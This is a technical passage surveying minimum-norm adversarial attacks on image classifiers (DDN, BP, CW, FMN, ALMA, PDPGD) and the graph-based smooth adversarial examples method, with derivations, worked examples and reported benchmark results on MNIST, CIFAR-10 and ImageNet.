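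On the worked example, the first gradient already points in the right direction, so the attack only has to adjust the radius. The radius grows by 5 percent per step and passes 2 at the fifteenth step, reaching 2.08. It then shrinks to 1.97, where the attack fails, and grows to 2.07, where the attack succeeds, and this cycle repeats. Each shrink and growth together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the best distortion falls by 0.25 percent every two steps. After 30 more steps it is 2.002.

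Rony and colleagues describe this slow decrease as a finer search for the best radius, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as an oscillation that takes a long time to settle. Both descriptions fit, since the search becomes precise but computes about half its gradients on the wrong side of the boundary.

An attack that repeatedly crosses the boundary should return the best image it has seen. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations return the last one, which may be more distorted than necessary or may not fool the classifier at all. Their benchmark itself stores the best image, so this mistake does not affect an attack's score.

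The fixed 5 percent change also limits how much DDN can adjust the radius in a short run. Ignoring clipping and rounding, the radius after 20 steps is at most $1.05^{20}$, or 2.65. It is at least about 0.40, because the first change is always an increase. With 100 steps, the lower limit drops to under 0.01. Rony and colleagues chose γ so that a 100-step run could find a change of one grey level in one pixel.

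These limits help explain why DDN does poorly with 20 gradients. With that number, it succeeded on only 82 percent of MNIST images, probably because some needed a radius that it reached too late or not at all. The lower limit worsens its results on images that need very little distortion.

### BP: along the boundary

BP separates reaching the wrong class from reducing distortion. In its first stage, it takes normalised gradient steps of length $\alpha\gamma_k$ until the classifier is wrong, without trying to stay close to the original. The factor

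$$\gamma_k = 0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{k}{K+1}$$

rises towards 1 over a run of K steps, and α is 2. On ImageNet, this stage took an average of 3 steps out of 20, or 8 out of 100.

The second stage uses the remaining steps to reduce distortion. The points near $x_k$ with the same loss as $x_k$ form a surface whose tangent plane at $x_k$ is perpendicular to the gradient. Short steps within that plane change the loss very little, so BP can use them to shorten the perturbation without immediately undoing the misclassification.

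If the classifier is wrong on $x_k$, BP aims for a smaller distortion, $\varepsilon = \gamma_k\|r_k\|_2$. Let $a = r_k \cdot \hat g_k$ be the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient. The point of the plane closest to the original image is $v = x + a\hat g_k$, and BP moves towards it:

$$x_{k+1} = v + \sqrt{\max(\varepsilon^2 - a^2,\, 0)}\;\frac{x_k - v}{\|x_k - v\|_2}.$$

If the plane contains points at distance ε from the original image, the attack moves from $x_k$ to the nearest of them. If v, the plane's closest point to the original, is further away than ε, the attack moves to v. If $x_k$ already equals v, the attack stays there.

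If the classifier is right on $x_k$, the attack has slipped back across the boundary. BP then allows a larger distortion, $\varepsilon = \|r_k\|_2/\gamma_k$, and moves straight against the gradient until it reaches it:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \Bigl(a + \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 - \|r_k\|_2^2 + a^2}\Bigr)\hat g_k.$$

Because $\gamma_k$ approaches 1, both kinds of move get smaller as the run goes on. After each one, BP rounds the pixels.

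A two-pixel example illustrates the first case. The original image is at (0, 0), the current one is at (4, 3), and the gradient points straight down. The distortion is 5. With $\gamma_k = 0.7$, the target distortion is 3.5, so BP moves sideways to (1.80, 3). This reduces the distortion to 3.5 without changing the height, which determines the loss. The next move goes to (0, 3), where the distortion is 3.

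If the boundary is a horizontal line at height 2, however, a distortion of 2 would be enough, but BP cannot reach it. BP minimises distortion on the surface where the first stage ended, which may lie well beyond the boundary. The same happens with the linear classifier from before. In a 20-step run, the first two steps, of lengths 1.40 and 1.43, move the image a distance of 2.83. The perturbation is already perpendicular to the boundary, so the second stage leaves the distortion at 2.83.

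A network's boundary is curved, so a move within the plane usually changes the loss a little and may take the image across the boundary. If it does, BP takes a short step to return the image to the wrong class. This probably keeps BP from stalling as it does on a flat boundary. Its measured distortions on photographs are low.

Zhang and colleagues describe BP as a mirror image of PGD2. PGD2 lowers the classification loss at a fixed distortion, whereas BP lowers the distortion at a roughly fixed loss.

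### The 2019 comparison

*Walking on the Edge* compares these attacks at equal numbers of gradient computations. The ImageNet results use Inception v3 and 1,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 results use a small network with nine convolutional layers and an accuracy of 0.927. All distortions are for images with rounded pixel values. For CW, "5 × 20" means five weights with 20 iterations each.

| Attack | Gradients | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: average distortion | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: average distortion |
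|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.88 | 9.18 | 0.95 | 5.65 |
| I-FGSM | 20 | 1.00 | 4.90 | 1.00 | 3.54 |
| I-FGSM | 100 | 1.00 | 4.90 | 1.00 | 3.53 |
| PGD2 | 20 | 0.63 | 3.63 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| PGD2 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| CW | 5 × 20 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| CW | 1 × 100 | 0.97 | 2.57 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 20 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| DDN | 100 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
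| BP | 20 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| BP | 100 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

On ImageNet, BP reached a lower distortion with 20 gradients than DDN did with 100. BP's average distortion with 20 gradients was 0.35, whereas DDN's radius can only shrink to about 0.40 in 20 steps. Part of BP's advantage at 20 gradients therefore comes from DDN's fixed rate of shrinking, and that part might disappear with a larger γ.

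On CIFAR-10 with 100 gradients, DDN's average distortion was 0.21, against 0.30 for BP. BP also failed on 3 percent of the images, so its average may even be too favorable. Rounding seems to explain DDN's lead, since BP was slightly ahead without it, at 0.18 against 0.20. On MNIST with 100 gradients, the two were close, at 1.37 for BP and 1.41 for DDN.

The number of gradients is a fair measure of computing time here, since 100 iterations on ImageNet took between 1.08 and 1.53 seconds per image for all the iterative attacks, and only I-FGSM was faster than BP. Zhang and colleagues tuned BP's two parameters on separate validation images in runs of 20 iterations, but left DDN at its default settings. BP's distortion changed little over most of the parameter values they tried, so the uneven tuning probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 0.35 against 1.18.

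The small budget hurt CW most, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Five weights cannot cover the range that different images need, and 20 iterations leave little time to correct a large first swing. Using a single weight for all images gave a worse result on ImageNet, at 2.57.

Rony and colleagues showed in 2018 how much a larger budget helps. They ran untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The 2019 comparison used different images, so only differences within the following table are exact.

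| Attack | Average gradients used | Success | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, 4 weights × 25 iterations | 63 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| CW, 1 weight × 100 iterations | 48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CW, 9 weights × 10,000 iterations | 21,309 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 100 | 0.996 | 0.38 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

CW used fewer gradients than its settings allow because it stopped when it no longer made progress. The full search cut CW's distortion by 70 percent compared with the four-weight version, but took more than 35 hours for the 1,000 images. DDN found smaller perturbations in under ten minutes. On MNIST, CW with the full search found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN with 1,000 iterations, averaging 1.40 against 1.42.

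A CW distortion of 1.70 on Inception v3 thus reflects the limit of 100 gradients more than the network itself, which matters wherever CW is the baseline. But more iterations alone do not bring CW's distortion down to DDN's. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports that, in tests on three ImageNet networks, CW had a median distortion of 0.57 with either about 7,200 or about 67,500 forward passes per image, while DDN reached 0.51 with 100.

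### Later solvers

More recent attacks build on DDN and CW but are more efficient, usually because they start with a better guess at the radius or adjust the weight during the run.

#### FMN

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), from Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, develops DDN. Until it finds its first adversarial image, FMN sets the radius by treating the network as linear:

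$$\varepsilon_k = \|r_{k-1}\|_2 + \frac{m(x_{k-1})}{\|\nabla m(x_{k-1})\|_2}.$$

This is the current distortion plus the estimated remaining distance. In the worked example, it is 0 + 10/5 = 2 at the first step, whereas DDN takes fifteen steps to reach 2.

After the first success, FMN shrinks or grows the radius by a fraction $\gamma_k$, as DDN does, but after each success it also caps the radius at the smallest distortion found so far. The fraction decreases along a cosine curve during the run, so the oscillations across the boundary get smaller. Each iteration also takes a normalised gradient step on the logit margin and projects the result onto the ball of the current radius. Unlike DDN, FMN doesn't stretch perturbations that are already inside the ball.

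Pintor and colleagues made this last change to make the method work for other norms, because constant rescaling interferes with the search when a perturbation should alter only a few pixels. FMN covers the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, but on L2 they report results only comparable to those of the best existing attacks. FMN can also start from an image of another class, using ten steps of binary search to find a point near the boundary. *HO-FMN (2024)*, a later version that tunes the attack's settings, starts with an infinite radius so that the radius does not restrict the first exploratory steps.

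#### ALMA

ALMA keeps CW's idea of adding distortion and a classification term, but updates the weight at every iteration. It comes from a family of optimisation methods called augmented Lagrangians. These minimise

$$\|r\|_2 + P(c, \rho, \mu),$$

where c measures how far the image is from being misclassified, and P is a penalty with two parameters. The multiplier μ is the slope of the penalty at c = 0, so it plays the part of CW's λ. The parameter ρ controls how sharply the penalty bends.

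ALMA computes c by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all logits by the same number has no effect on c. This removes one source of gradient masking. After each evaluation, the attack uses the slope of P at the current c as the proposed value for the next μ. If ρ and μ are both 1, the slope is 2.13 at c = 0.5 and 0.44 at c = −0.5. The weight μ therefore rises while the classifier is right and falls once it is wrong, without restarting the search.

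A textbook augmented Lagrangian method solves each minimisation approximately before it changes μ, which takes too long for an attack limited to a few hundred steps. Changing μ at every step is faster but makes μ jump. ALMA smooths these jumps by averaging the old and proposed values of μ. In its 1,000-step version, the new μ is 90 percent the old value and 10 percent the proposal, so in the example above, μ would move from 1 to 1.11 or 0.94. For one MNIST digit, this smoothing reduced the final distortion from 2.13 to 1.71.

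Every ten steps, ALMA raises ρ by 20 percent if it has found no adversarial image and c has stopped improving. Its step size stays constant until the first success and then decays. On the three ImageNet networks mentioned above, the median distortion after 100 iterations was 0.38 for both ALMA and FMN and 0.51 for DDN.

#### PDGD and PDPGD

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, reach a similar design by treating the attack as a two-player game. One player adjusts the perturbation to minimise the sum of its norm and a weighted classification loss. The other adjusts the weight to maximise that sum, which increases the penalty while the classifier is still correct. CW fully optimises the perturbation for every weight that its binary search tries. Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) updates both the perturbation and the weight at every iteration, so a single run replaces the repeated ones.

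The condition "the classifier is wrong" has no useful gradient, because it switches abruptly from false to true at the decision boundary. Matyasko and Chau replace it with the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{m})$, which is smooth everywhere, whereas CW's margin loss has a kink where it reaches zero.

The proximal version, PDPGD, handles norms that are not differentiable everywhere. It takes a gradient step on the classification loss alone, then accounts for the norm in a separate step that has an exact solution. For the L1 norm, that step moves every entry of the perturbation towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets entries whose magnitude is below that amount to zero.

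#### Minimum-norm APGD

The fixed-budget attack APGD chooses its own step sizes. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a version that also changes the radius during a single run. It sets the first radius using the same linear estimate as FMN. It then shrinks the radius towards the best distortion found so far after each success and expands the radius after each failure, by amounts that decay over the run.

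The step length scales with the radius, so the attack does not overshoot when the ball is small. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve its step and return to the best adversarial image it has found. For the L2 norm, the other updates are the same as in ordinary APGD. Scionis and colleagues gave this attack 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, per run, the same as the other solvers they tested, including DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD.

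## How smoothness guided by the image is built into an attack

Shuffling a perturbation's entries among the pixels does not change its L2 norm, so minimising L2 distortion does not encourage similar changes in neighbouring pixels. Popular attacks tend to produce noisy patterns that natural images do not contain. In *Smooth adversarial examples*, Zhang and colleagues wanted a perturbation that is smooth wherever the image is smooth, for instance across a clear sky, but can vary in textured areas and change sharply at edges.

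This attack takes its smoothing weights from the image being attacked, so that neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts where their colours are similar, but not necessarily where their colours are very different. Other smooth attacks remove fine detail from the whole perturbation, regardless of the image's content.

### The comparison with watermarking

Zhang and colleagues compare their task with digital watermarking, which hides a faint pattern in an image so that a detector can recognise it later, for example to identify illegal copies. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) had already described how close the two fields are. A watermark detector is a two-class classifier that separates marked images from unmarked ones. Someone who wants to erase a watermark looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the two classes, which is the same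 minimum-distortion problem.

*Smooth adversarial examples* compares the attacker to the person who adds a watermark to an image. Adding a watermark pushes the image into the region that the detector recognises, while an attack pushes the image out of the region of its true class. In both cases the change should go unnoticed. Texture and contours can hide strong changes, but changes to flat areas leave noticeable artefacts, so watermark designers shape the watermark to fit the image.

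In watermarking, this shaping lets the designer add a stronger signal, which makes the watermark more robust. The comparison is therefore a reason to expect perturbations that are harder to see, but not ones with a smaller L2 norm.

### Turning the picture into a graph

The method treats the image as a graph with one node per pixel, or 89,401 nodes for an Inception v3 input. Each pair of different pixels i and j has a weight

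$$w_{ij} = k_c(x_i, x_j)\, k_s(p_i, p_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the colour of pixel i and $p_i$ its position. A pixel has no link to itself, so $w_{ii} = 0$. The factor $k_c$ falls as the two colours become less similar. The factor $k_s$ falls with distance and is usually zero except for nearest neighbours. If each pixel has links only to the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it, an Inception v3 input has about 178,000 links out of four billion possible pairs.

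Both factors usually follow a Gaussian or a Laplacian curve. Zhang and colleagues used the Laplacian curve $e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|/\sigma}$ for colour. With σ = 0.1, two grey pixels that differ by 0.02 get a colour factor of 0.82, and two that differ by 0.5 get 0.007. The width σ determines what counts as an edge, but Zhang and colleagues do not include it in the settings they list.

A good width for the Gaussian colour factor can be hard to find. In *A Closed-form Solution to Photorealistic Image Stylization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) applied the same kind of smoothing to photographs they had restyled to match another, such as a daytime scene turned into night. When they used a Gaussian colour factor, a poor width either smoothed the whole photograph too much or left patches of the same sky in different shades of blue. They switched to weights based on the mean and variance of the colours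 in a small window, which worked well in different regions at once. An attack that uses one width for the whole image may have the same problem.

### Balancing smoothness against fidelity

Let z be any perturbation and r its smoothed version. The degree of a pixel, $\deg(i) = \sum_j w_{ij}$, is the sum of its weights. Smoothing means choosing the r that minimises

$$\varphi_\alpha(r,z) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left\|\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\deg(i)}} - \frac{r_j}{\sqrt{\deg(j)}}\right\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\sum_i \|r_i - z_i\|^2.$$

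The first term measures roughness. It is large when pixels with a strong link change by different amounts. The second measures how far r has moved from z, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the balance between the two. (In the previous section α was a step length. Here it always refers to smoothing.)

This objective comes from machine learning with few labels. *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, 2003) used it to guess the labels of many examples from the labels of a few. In one test, the data points form two interlocking crescents, and only two points have labels. The labels spread from neighbour to neighbour along each crescent but do not cross the gap between them. In the attack, the perturbation takes the place of the labels, and an edge in the image that of the gap.

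The minimum has a closed form. Let $\tilde W$ be the matrix with entries $w_{ij}/\sqrt{\deg(i)\deg(j)}$ and I the identity matrix. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\alpha(I - \tilde W)r + (1-\alpha)(r - z) = 0,$$

and solving for r gives

$$r = s_\alpha(z) = L_\alpha^{-1} z, \qquad L_\alpha = \frac{I - \alpha \tilde W}{1-\alpha}.$$

The matrix $L_\alpha$ is the regularised Laplacian of the graph. It always has an inverse, because the eigenvalues of $\tilde W$ lie between −1 and 1 and α is below 1. The same matrix smooths the red, green and blue channels of the perturbation separately. Smoothing is linear, so smoothing a sum of perturbations gives the sum of their smoothed versions.

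### Four pixels and an edge

Consider a row of four pixels, two dark and then two bright. The weight is 1 within each pair and 0 across the edge between them. Every degree is 1, and for each pair the formula reduces to

$$\begin{pmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \alpha \\ \alpha & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With α = 0.95, the perturbation (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (0.513, 0.487, 0, 0). The change spreads almost evenly over the two dark pixels and stops at the edge.

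The result is slightly uneven because a small difference between the two pixels lowers the penalty for moving away from z by more than it raises the penalty for roughness. The objective is 0.95 at z, all from roughness, and 0.025 at the perfectly even (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), all from moving away from z. At the solution it is 0.0244.

In the dark pair, smoothing leaves an even change of (1, 1) as it is but shrinks an alternating change of (1, −1) to (0.026, −0.026), a 39th of its size. It acts on the bright pair in the same way but separately, so a perturbation can brighten the dark pixels and darken the bright ones without losing smoothness.

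A smoothing operator can also measure smoothness. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds no established measure of how smooth a perturbation is and proposes using how much smoothing changes it. Smoothing (1, 0, 0, 0) once gives (0.513, 0.487, 0, 0), an L2 change of 0.69, and smoothing it again changes it by only 0.018. But the score depends on the operator. A Gaussian blur, which the paper uses, would spread the perturbation across the edge, so (0.513, 0.487, 0, 0) would score as fairly rough.

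### Row normalisation

When pixels have different degrees, dividing by $\sqrt{\deg(i)}$ makes smoothing distort a change that is already even. In a row of three pixels with a weight of 1 between neighbours, the middle pixel has degree 2 and the outer ones have degree 1. With α = 0.95, smoothing turns a change of (1, 1, 1) into about (0.857, 1.202, 0.857). In a photograph, this would tend to strengthen changes in flat areas, where pixels have many similar neighbours and high degrees, and where changes are easiest to see.

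Zhang and colleagues correct this by smoothing an image of ones and dividing by the result, pixel by pixel:

$$\hat s_\alpha(z) = \frac{s_\alpha(z)}{s_\alpha(\mathbf{1})}.$$

The correction makes each row of the smoothing matrix sum to 1, so each output value is a weighted average of the input values and a uniform change stays uniform. In the four-pixel example, the rows already sum to 1, so the correction has no effect.

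Another effect of the degrees remains, which is that only relative weights matter. If every weight in a region is a hundred times smaller, the degrees are too, and $\tilde W$ stays the same. In a row of four pixels that alternate between dark and bright, with links only between direct neighbours, all three weights are equal and possibly tiny. Smoothing at α = 0.95 still turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into about (0.264, 0.215, 0.186, 0.175), just as it would if all four pixels had the same colour.

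A perturbation is therefore less free to vary in textured areas than the aim suggests. Real texture is irregular, so a pixel often resembles one neighbour much more than the others, and changes mostly spread within small groups of similar pixels. Links to diagonal neighbours would also help spread changes on a checkerboard, where those neighbours have the same colour. Strong smoothing does not come from low contrast between neighbours, and high contrast alone does not prevent it.

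### How far a change spreads

The inverse in the smoothing formula equals an infinite sum:

$$s_\alpha(z) = (1-\alpha)\left(z + \alpha \tilde W z + \alpha^2 \tilde W^2 z + \dots\right).$$

Each multiplication by $\tilde W$ moves the change one link. In the dark pair, successive terms alternate between the two pixels, so the first pixel receives 0.05 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) ≈ 0.513.

*Fast Spectral Ranking for Similarity Search* (Iscen, Avrithis and colleagues, 2017) uses the same operator to find similar images in large collections. It relates the operator to a random walk in which a particle moves to a neighbour with probability α and otherwise starts again. On average, the particle makes α/(1 − α) moves before restarting. On a flat area where each pixel has four equal links, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is the square root of that number.

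Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.95 for MNIST and 0.997 for ImageNet, which correspond to 19 and 332 moves, or about 4 and 18 pixels. With α = 0, smoothing returns z unchanged. As α approaches 1, the normalised output becomes constant over every connected region.

A high α also makes edges leak. The colour factor is never exactly zero, so pixels on opposite sides of an edge normally keep a weak link. If the weight across the edge in the first example is 0.01 instead of 0, the perturbation (1, 0, 0, 0) gives these results after normalisation:

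| α | Dark pair | Bright pair | Share that crosses the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.474, 0.446 | 0.039, 0.037 | 8% |
| 0.997 | 0.309, 0.307 | 0.191, 0.191 | 38% |

The random walk explains the difference. A particle next to the edge crosses it only about once in a hundred moves, but at α = 0.997 it makes hundreds of moves. A real edge has many pixels on each side, and a particle spends most of its time away from the edge, so it would cross less often. Still, the setting for photographs needs much smaller weights at edges than the setting for digits does.

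### Smoothing each gradient

The simplest way to use this operator in an attack is to smooth each gradient before taking the step. Zhang and colleagues do this with PGD2, the attack that follows the gradient inside a ball of radius ε. With $g_k$ for the gradient at $x_k$ and η for the step length, smoothed PGD2 computes

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon\left(x_k - \eta\,\frac{\hat s_\alpha(g_k)}{\|\hat s_\alpha(g_k)\|_2}\right)\right).$$

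The attack is called qPGD2, where the q stands for "quick and dirty". Because smoothing is linear and the projection only rescales the perturbation, the whole perturbation is a smoothed combination of the gradients, as long as no pixel value reaches 0 or 1.

They also say that the attack can be seen as projected gradient descent on the perturbations that are smooth like the image. This is only loosely true, because smoothing a perturbation a second time changes it slightly, whereas a second projection would have no effect.

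Smoothing the gradient can turn the attack's steps in a less effective direction. Suppose that in the dark pair the margin is 1 and its gradient is (−3, 2), so an attacker should raise the first pixel and lower the second. Without smoothing, and with no limits on pixel values, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (0.231, −0.154), with a distortion of 0.28. Smoothing changes the gradient to (−0.564, −0.436). A step against this gradient raises both pixels, and raising the second cancels part of the reduction in margin from raising the first. Per unit of distortion, the smoothed direction lowers the margin only 32 percent as much as the unsmoothed one, so the attack needs a distortion of 0.87.

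Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for why the attack needed a stronger perturbation to succeed on some images. The smoothed gradient had little correlation with the original one, so it did little to lower the classification loss. Normalisation makes this worse because the attack scales whatever gradient remains after smoothing to a full step, however small it is.

In unusual cases, a short step against the smoothed gradient raises the loss. For example, in a row of three pixels with equal links, α = 0.997 turns the gradient (1, −1.8, 1) into about (−0.158, −0.162, −0.158), and such a step raises the loss slightly. Row normalisation causes this. Without it, the smoothing matrix is symmetric and positive definite, so the step always lowers the loss.

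### A penalty between neighbours

Another option is to add the roughness of the perturbation to CW's weighted sum of distortion and classification loss:

$$\mu \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left\|\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\deg(i)}} - \frac{r_j}{\sqrt{\deg(j)}}\right\|^2.$$

The weight μ sets how much roughness costs. Zhang and colleagues consider this the straightforward choice but reject it because it works too slowly.

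The penalty's gradient at a pixel depends only on that pixel and the pixels linked to it, so each step of the attack passes a change on by only one link. Because the links are short, a change on the left side of a stretch of sky 100 pixels wide takes about 100 steps to affect the penalty's gradient on the right side, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. A larger μ makes neighbours agree more closely, but it does not let a change travel further per step.

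Longer links would speed this up, but smoothness would then no longer be a local property, and the number of links would grow quickly.

### A latent variable

Smooth CW carries out the whole smoothing at every step of the attack. It searches over a variable z of the same size as the image and uses $r = \hat s_\alpha(z)$ as the perturbation. The variable is latent, meaning that it never appears in the attacked image itself. In the notation used for CW earlier, the attack solves

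$$\min_z \; \|\hat s_\alpha(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\bigl(m(c(x + \hat s_\alpha(z))),\, 0\bigr),$$

where m is the margin and c cuts every pixel value back to [0,1]. Zhang and colleagues put λ in front of the distortion instead, which expresses the same trade-off with the weight inverted. The distortion term measures the smoothed perturbation, so z itself can be large at no cost.

The search starts at z = 0 and proceeds as in CW, with the Adam optimiser and several values of λ. In each step, the attack smooths z, adds the result to the image, clips the sum and runs the network on it. It then backpropagates the gradient to z and updates z.

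#### Where the constraint comes from

Zhang and colleagues derive this form by adding a penalty $\mu\varphi_\alpha(r, z)$ to the objective and minimising over r and z together. They say that as μ grows without limit, the penalty becomes the constraint $r = \hat s_\alpha(z)$.

The derivation does not quite work. Only this penalty in the objective depends on z, so the best choice is always z = r. This makes the fidelity term zero and leaves the earlier penalty between neighbours. If μ grows without limit, that penalty rules out all roughness, which is much stricter than the constraint. It is simpler to treat the constraint as a definition, in which the attack chooses z freely and the smoothing determines r.

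#### The backward pass

Smoothing multiplies z by a fixed matrix J, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to z directly:

$$\nabla_z = J^\top \nabla_r, \qquad J = C^{-1}L_\alpha^{-1}, \qquad J^\top = L_\alpha^{-1}C^{-1}.$$

Here C is the diagonal matrix of the values in $s_\alpha(\mathbf{1})$. The backward pass also smooths, but it divides by the row sums before smoothing rather than after.

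Suppose the loss depends only on the first pixel of the dark pair, with a gradient of (1, 0). The gradient with respect to z is then (0.513, 0.487). Changing z at the second pixel is almost as useful as changing it at the first, because the forward smoothing spreads either change across both pixels.

A plain gradient step on z therefore moves r in the direction $-JJ^\top\nabla_r$, which smooths the gradient twice. A short enough step always lowers the objective, since $\nabla_r \cdot JJ^\top \nabla_r$ equals the squared length of $J^\top\nabla_r$ and cannot be negative. Smoothed PGD2 has no such guarantee. Adam's steps differ from plain gradient steps because it scales each entry of z separately and carries over part of earlier steps, but it still uses the correct gradient for z.

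#### What the constraint excludes

If the smoothing is exact, the constraint excludes no perturbation, because the matrix J has an inverse and so every r is the smoothed version of some z. For example, the smallest perturbation for the dark pair with gradient (−3, 2) was (0.231, −0.154), which is hardly smooth. Smooth CW can still produce it at α = 0.95, with z = (7.54, −7.46).

Smoothing thus leaves the exact minimum of smooth CW's objective unchanged, so the smoothness has to come from the search. Starting from zero, the search can build an even change in a flat area with a z of the same size, but an alternating change of that size needs a z 39 times as large at α = 0.95 and 666 times as large at α = 0.997. A search that stops after a limited number of steps will therefore mostly have built smooth perturbations. Zhang and colleagues say that every iterate is smooth like the image. This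 fairly describes what such a search would find, but the formula does not guarantee it.

### Keeping pixel values valid

CW's change of variable defines the perturbation only implicitly, as the difference between the attacked image and the original. Smooth CW has to process the perturbation itself, so Zhang and colleagues go back to clipping inside the objective, even though Carlini and Wagner warned that pixel values can get stuck outside [0,1].

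Zhang and colleagues answer that smooth CW can still move a stuck pixel in two ways. First, the distortion term uses the perturbation before clipping, so it still pulls an excessive value back towards the original. Second, smoothing connects the pixel with its neighbours. If pixel 1 is stuck above 1 but pixel 2 is not, the classification loss still has a gradient at pixel 2, and the backward smoothing passes part of it to pixel 1's entry in z. Only the second way is new, because any attack that clips and has a separate distortion term already has the first.

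Clipping can also disturb the smoothness a little. Much of the background of an MNIST digit is exactly black, so clipping removes every negative change there and keeps the positive ones. The final perturbation therefore only partly matches the smoothed version of z. Its distortion is never higher than the value in the objective, because clipping never moves a pixel further from the original.

### Solving the system at every step

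For MNIST, the smoothing matrix has 784 rows and 784 columns. Zhang and colleagues compute its inverse once per image, then smooth by ordinary matrix multiplication. For an Inception v3 input, the inverse would have about eight billion nonzero entries, or 32 gigabytes at four bytes each, because chains of links connect almost every pixel to every other, at least weakly.

For photographs, they solve the linear system $L_\alpha r = z$ by conjugate gradients, an iterative method for symmetric positive-definite matrices. Each iteration only has to multiply a vector by $L_\alpha$, which takes little computation because nearly all of the matrix's entries are zero. *A Flexible Convolutional Solver with Application to Photorealistic Style Transfer* (2018) likewise notes that filters on image graphs take little computation if they need only products with a sparse matrix. *Efficient Diffusion on Region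 Manifolds* (2016) had already used conjugate gradients for the same kind of system in image search.

A simpler method is to repeat the update $r \leftarrow \alpha\tilde W r + (1-\alpha)z$, which Zhou and colleagues used to spread labels. Each round multiplies the error by at most α, so at α = 0.997 as much as 86 percent of the initial error may remain after 50 rounds. For conjugate gradients, the standard bound on the remaining error is about 4 percent after 50 iterations. Fifty iterations from a zero start can carry a change across at most 49 links, which is enough for most of the spread when the typical distance is 18 pixels.

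Zhang and colleagues run 50 iterations of conjugate gradients for the forward smoothing, which takes 0.33 seconds on average for ImageNet images and Inception v3. For the backward pass, they let the TensorFlow library differentiate through these iterations automatically, which takes 0.43 seconds. They could have run conjugate gradients again on the gradient, but automatic differentiation was easier to program. Smoothed PGD2 needs only the forward pass because it never differentiates through the smoothing.

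Smooth CW takes 205 seconds per image on average, compared with 47 for CW, so attacking 1,000 images one after another would take about 57 hours instead of 13. Zhang and colleagues were not aiming for speed and did little to optimise their own conjugate gradient code. Later in 2019, they argued in *Walking on the Edge* that an attack's speed also matters, especially for adversarial training, which needs new attacks throughout a network's training.

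The run times can also be used to roughly estimate the length of the search. *Smooth adversarial examples* gives CW's learning rate and initial weight but not its number of steps. If the two smoothing times apply to single images, each step of smooth CW takes 0.76 seconds longer than a step of CW, and the extra 158 seconds correspond to roughly 208 steps over all values of λ. This is far below the 200,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner allowed for each image.

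A faster version seems possible. In image search, one graph serves many queries, so Iscen and colleagues compute the graph's main eigenvectors once in advance, and each query then needs only a few matrix products. An attack needs a new graph for every image but solves hundreds of systems on it, so the same method might still save time. It would keep only the smoothest patterns, which would make smoothness a real restriction on r.

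## What the tests of smoothed against unconstrained attacks found

Zhang and colleagues compared smooth CW and smoothed PGD2 with plain CW and plain PGD2, and also with FGSM and I-FGSM. They attacked a small MNIST network and two photograph classifiers, Inception v3 and ResNetV2-50. The MNIST network has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it labels 99 percent of the test digits correctly. Inception v3 has an accuracy of 0.96 and ResNetV2-50 has an accuracy of 0.93. Only correctly classified photographs are attacked, about 960 and 930 of the 1,000, so a difference of 0.01 in success probability amounts to nine or ten images.

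### Settings

PGD2 and smoothed PGD2 ran at several L2 budgets, which ranged from 1 to 6 on MNIST.

Smooth CW apparently used the same optimiser settings as CW. The learning rate was 0.1 on both photographs and MNIST. On photographs, the weight λ on the classification loss started at 100 and the margin was 0, so the attack only had to reach the class boundary. On MNIST, λ started at 15 and the margin was 1, so a wrong class's logit had to exceed the true class's by at least 1. This margin probably raised the distortion of both CW versions on MNIST relative to PGD2, which has no margin.

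The CW settings are unusual. For photographs, the learning rate was 20 times the default of 0.005 in the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library of attacks, and the initial weight was 10,000 times the default of 0.01. According to the library's documentation, a smaller learning rate gives better results but takes longer to converge, and a smaller initial weight gives lower distortion, although the initial weight is unimportant if the attack tries many weights. That exception may not apply here, because the run times suggest only about 200 steps per image in total.

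### Results on undefended networks

Each cell gives the success probability, followed by the conditional average distortion.

| Attack | MNIST network | Inception v3 | ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 at 5.02 | 0.97 at 5.92 | 0.92 at 8.20 |
| I-FGSM | 1.00 at 2.69 | 1.00 at 5.54 | 0.99 at 7.58 |
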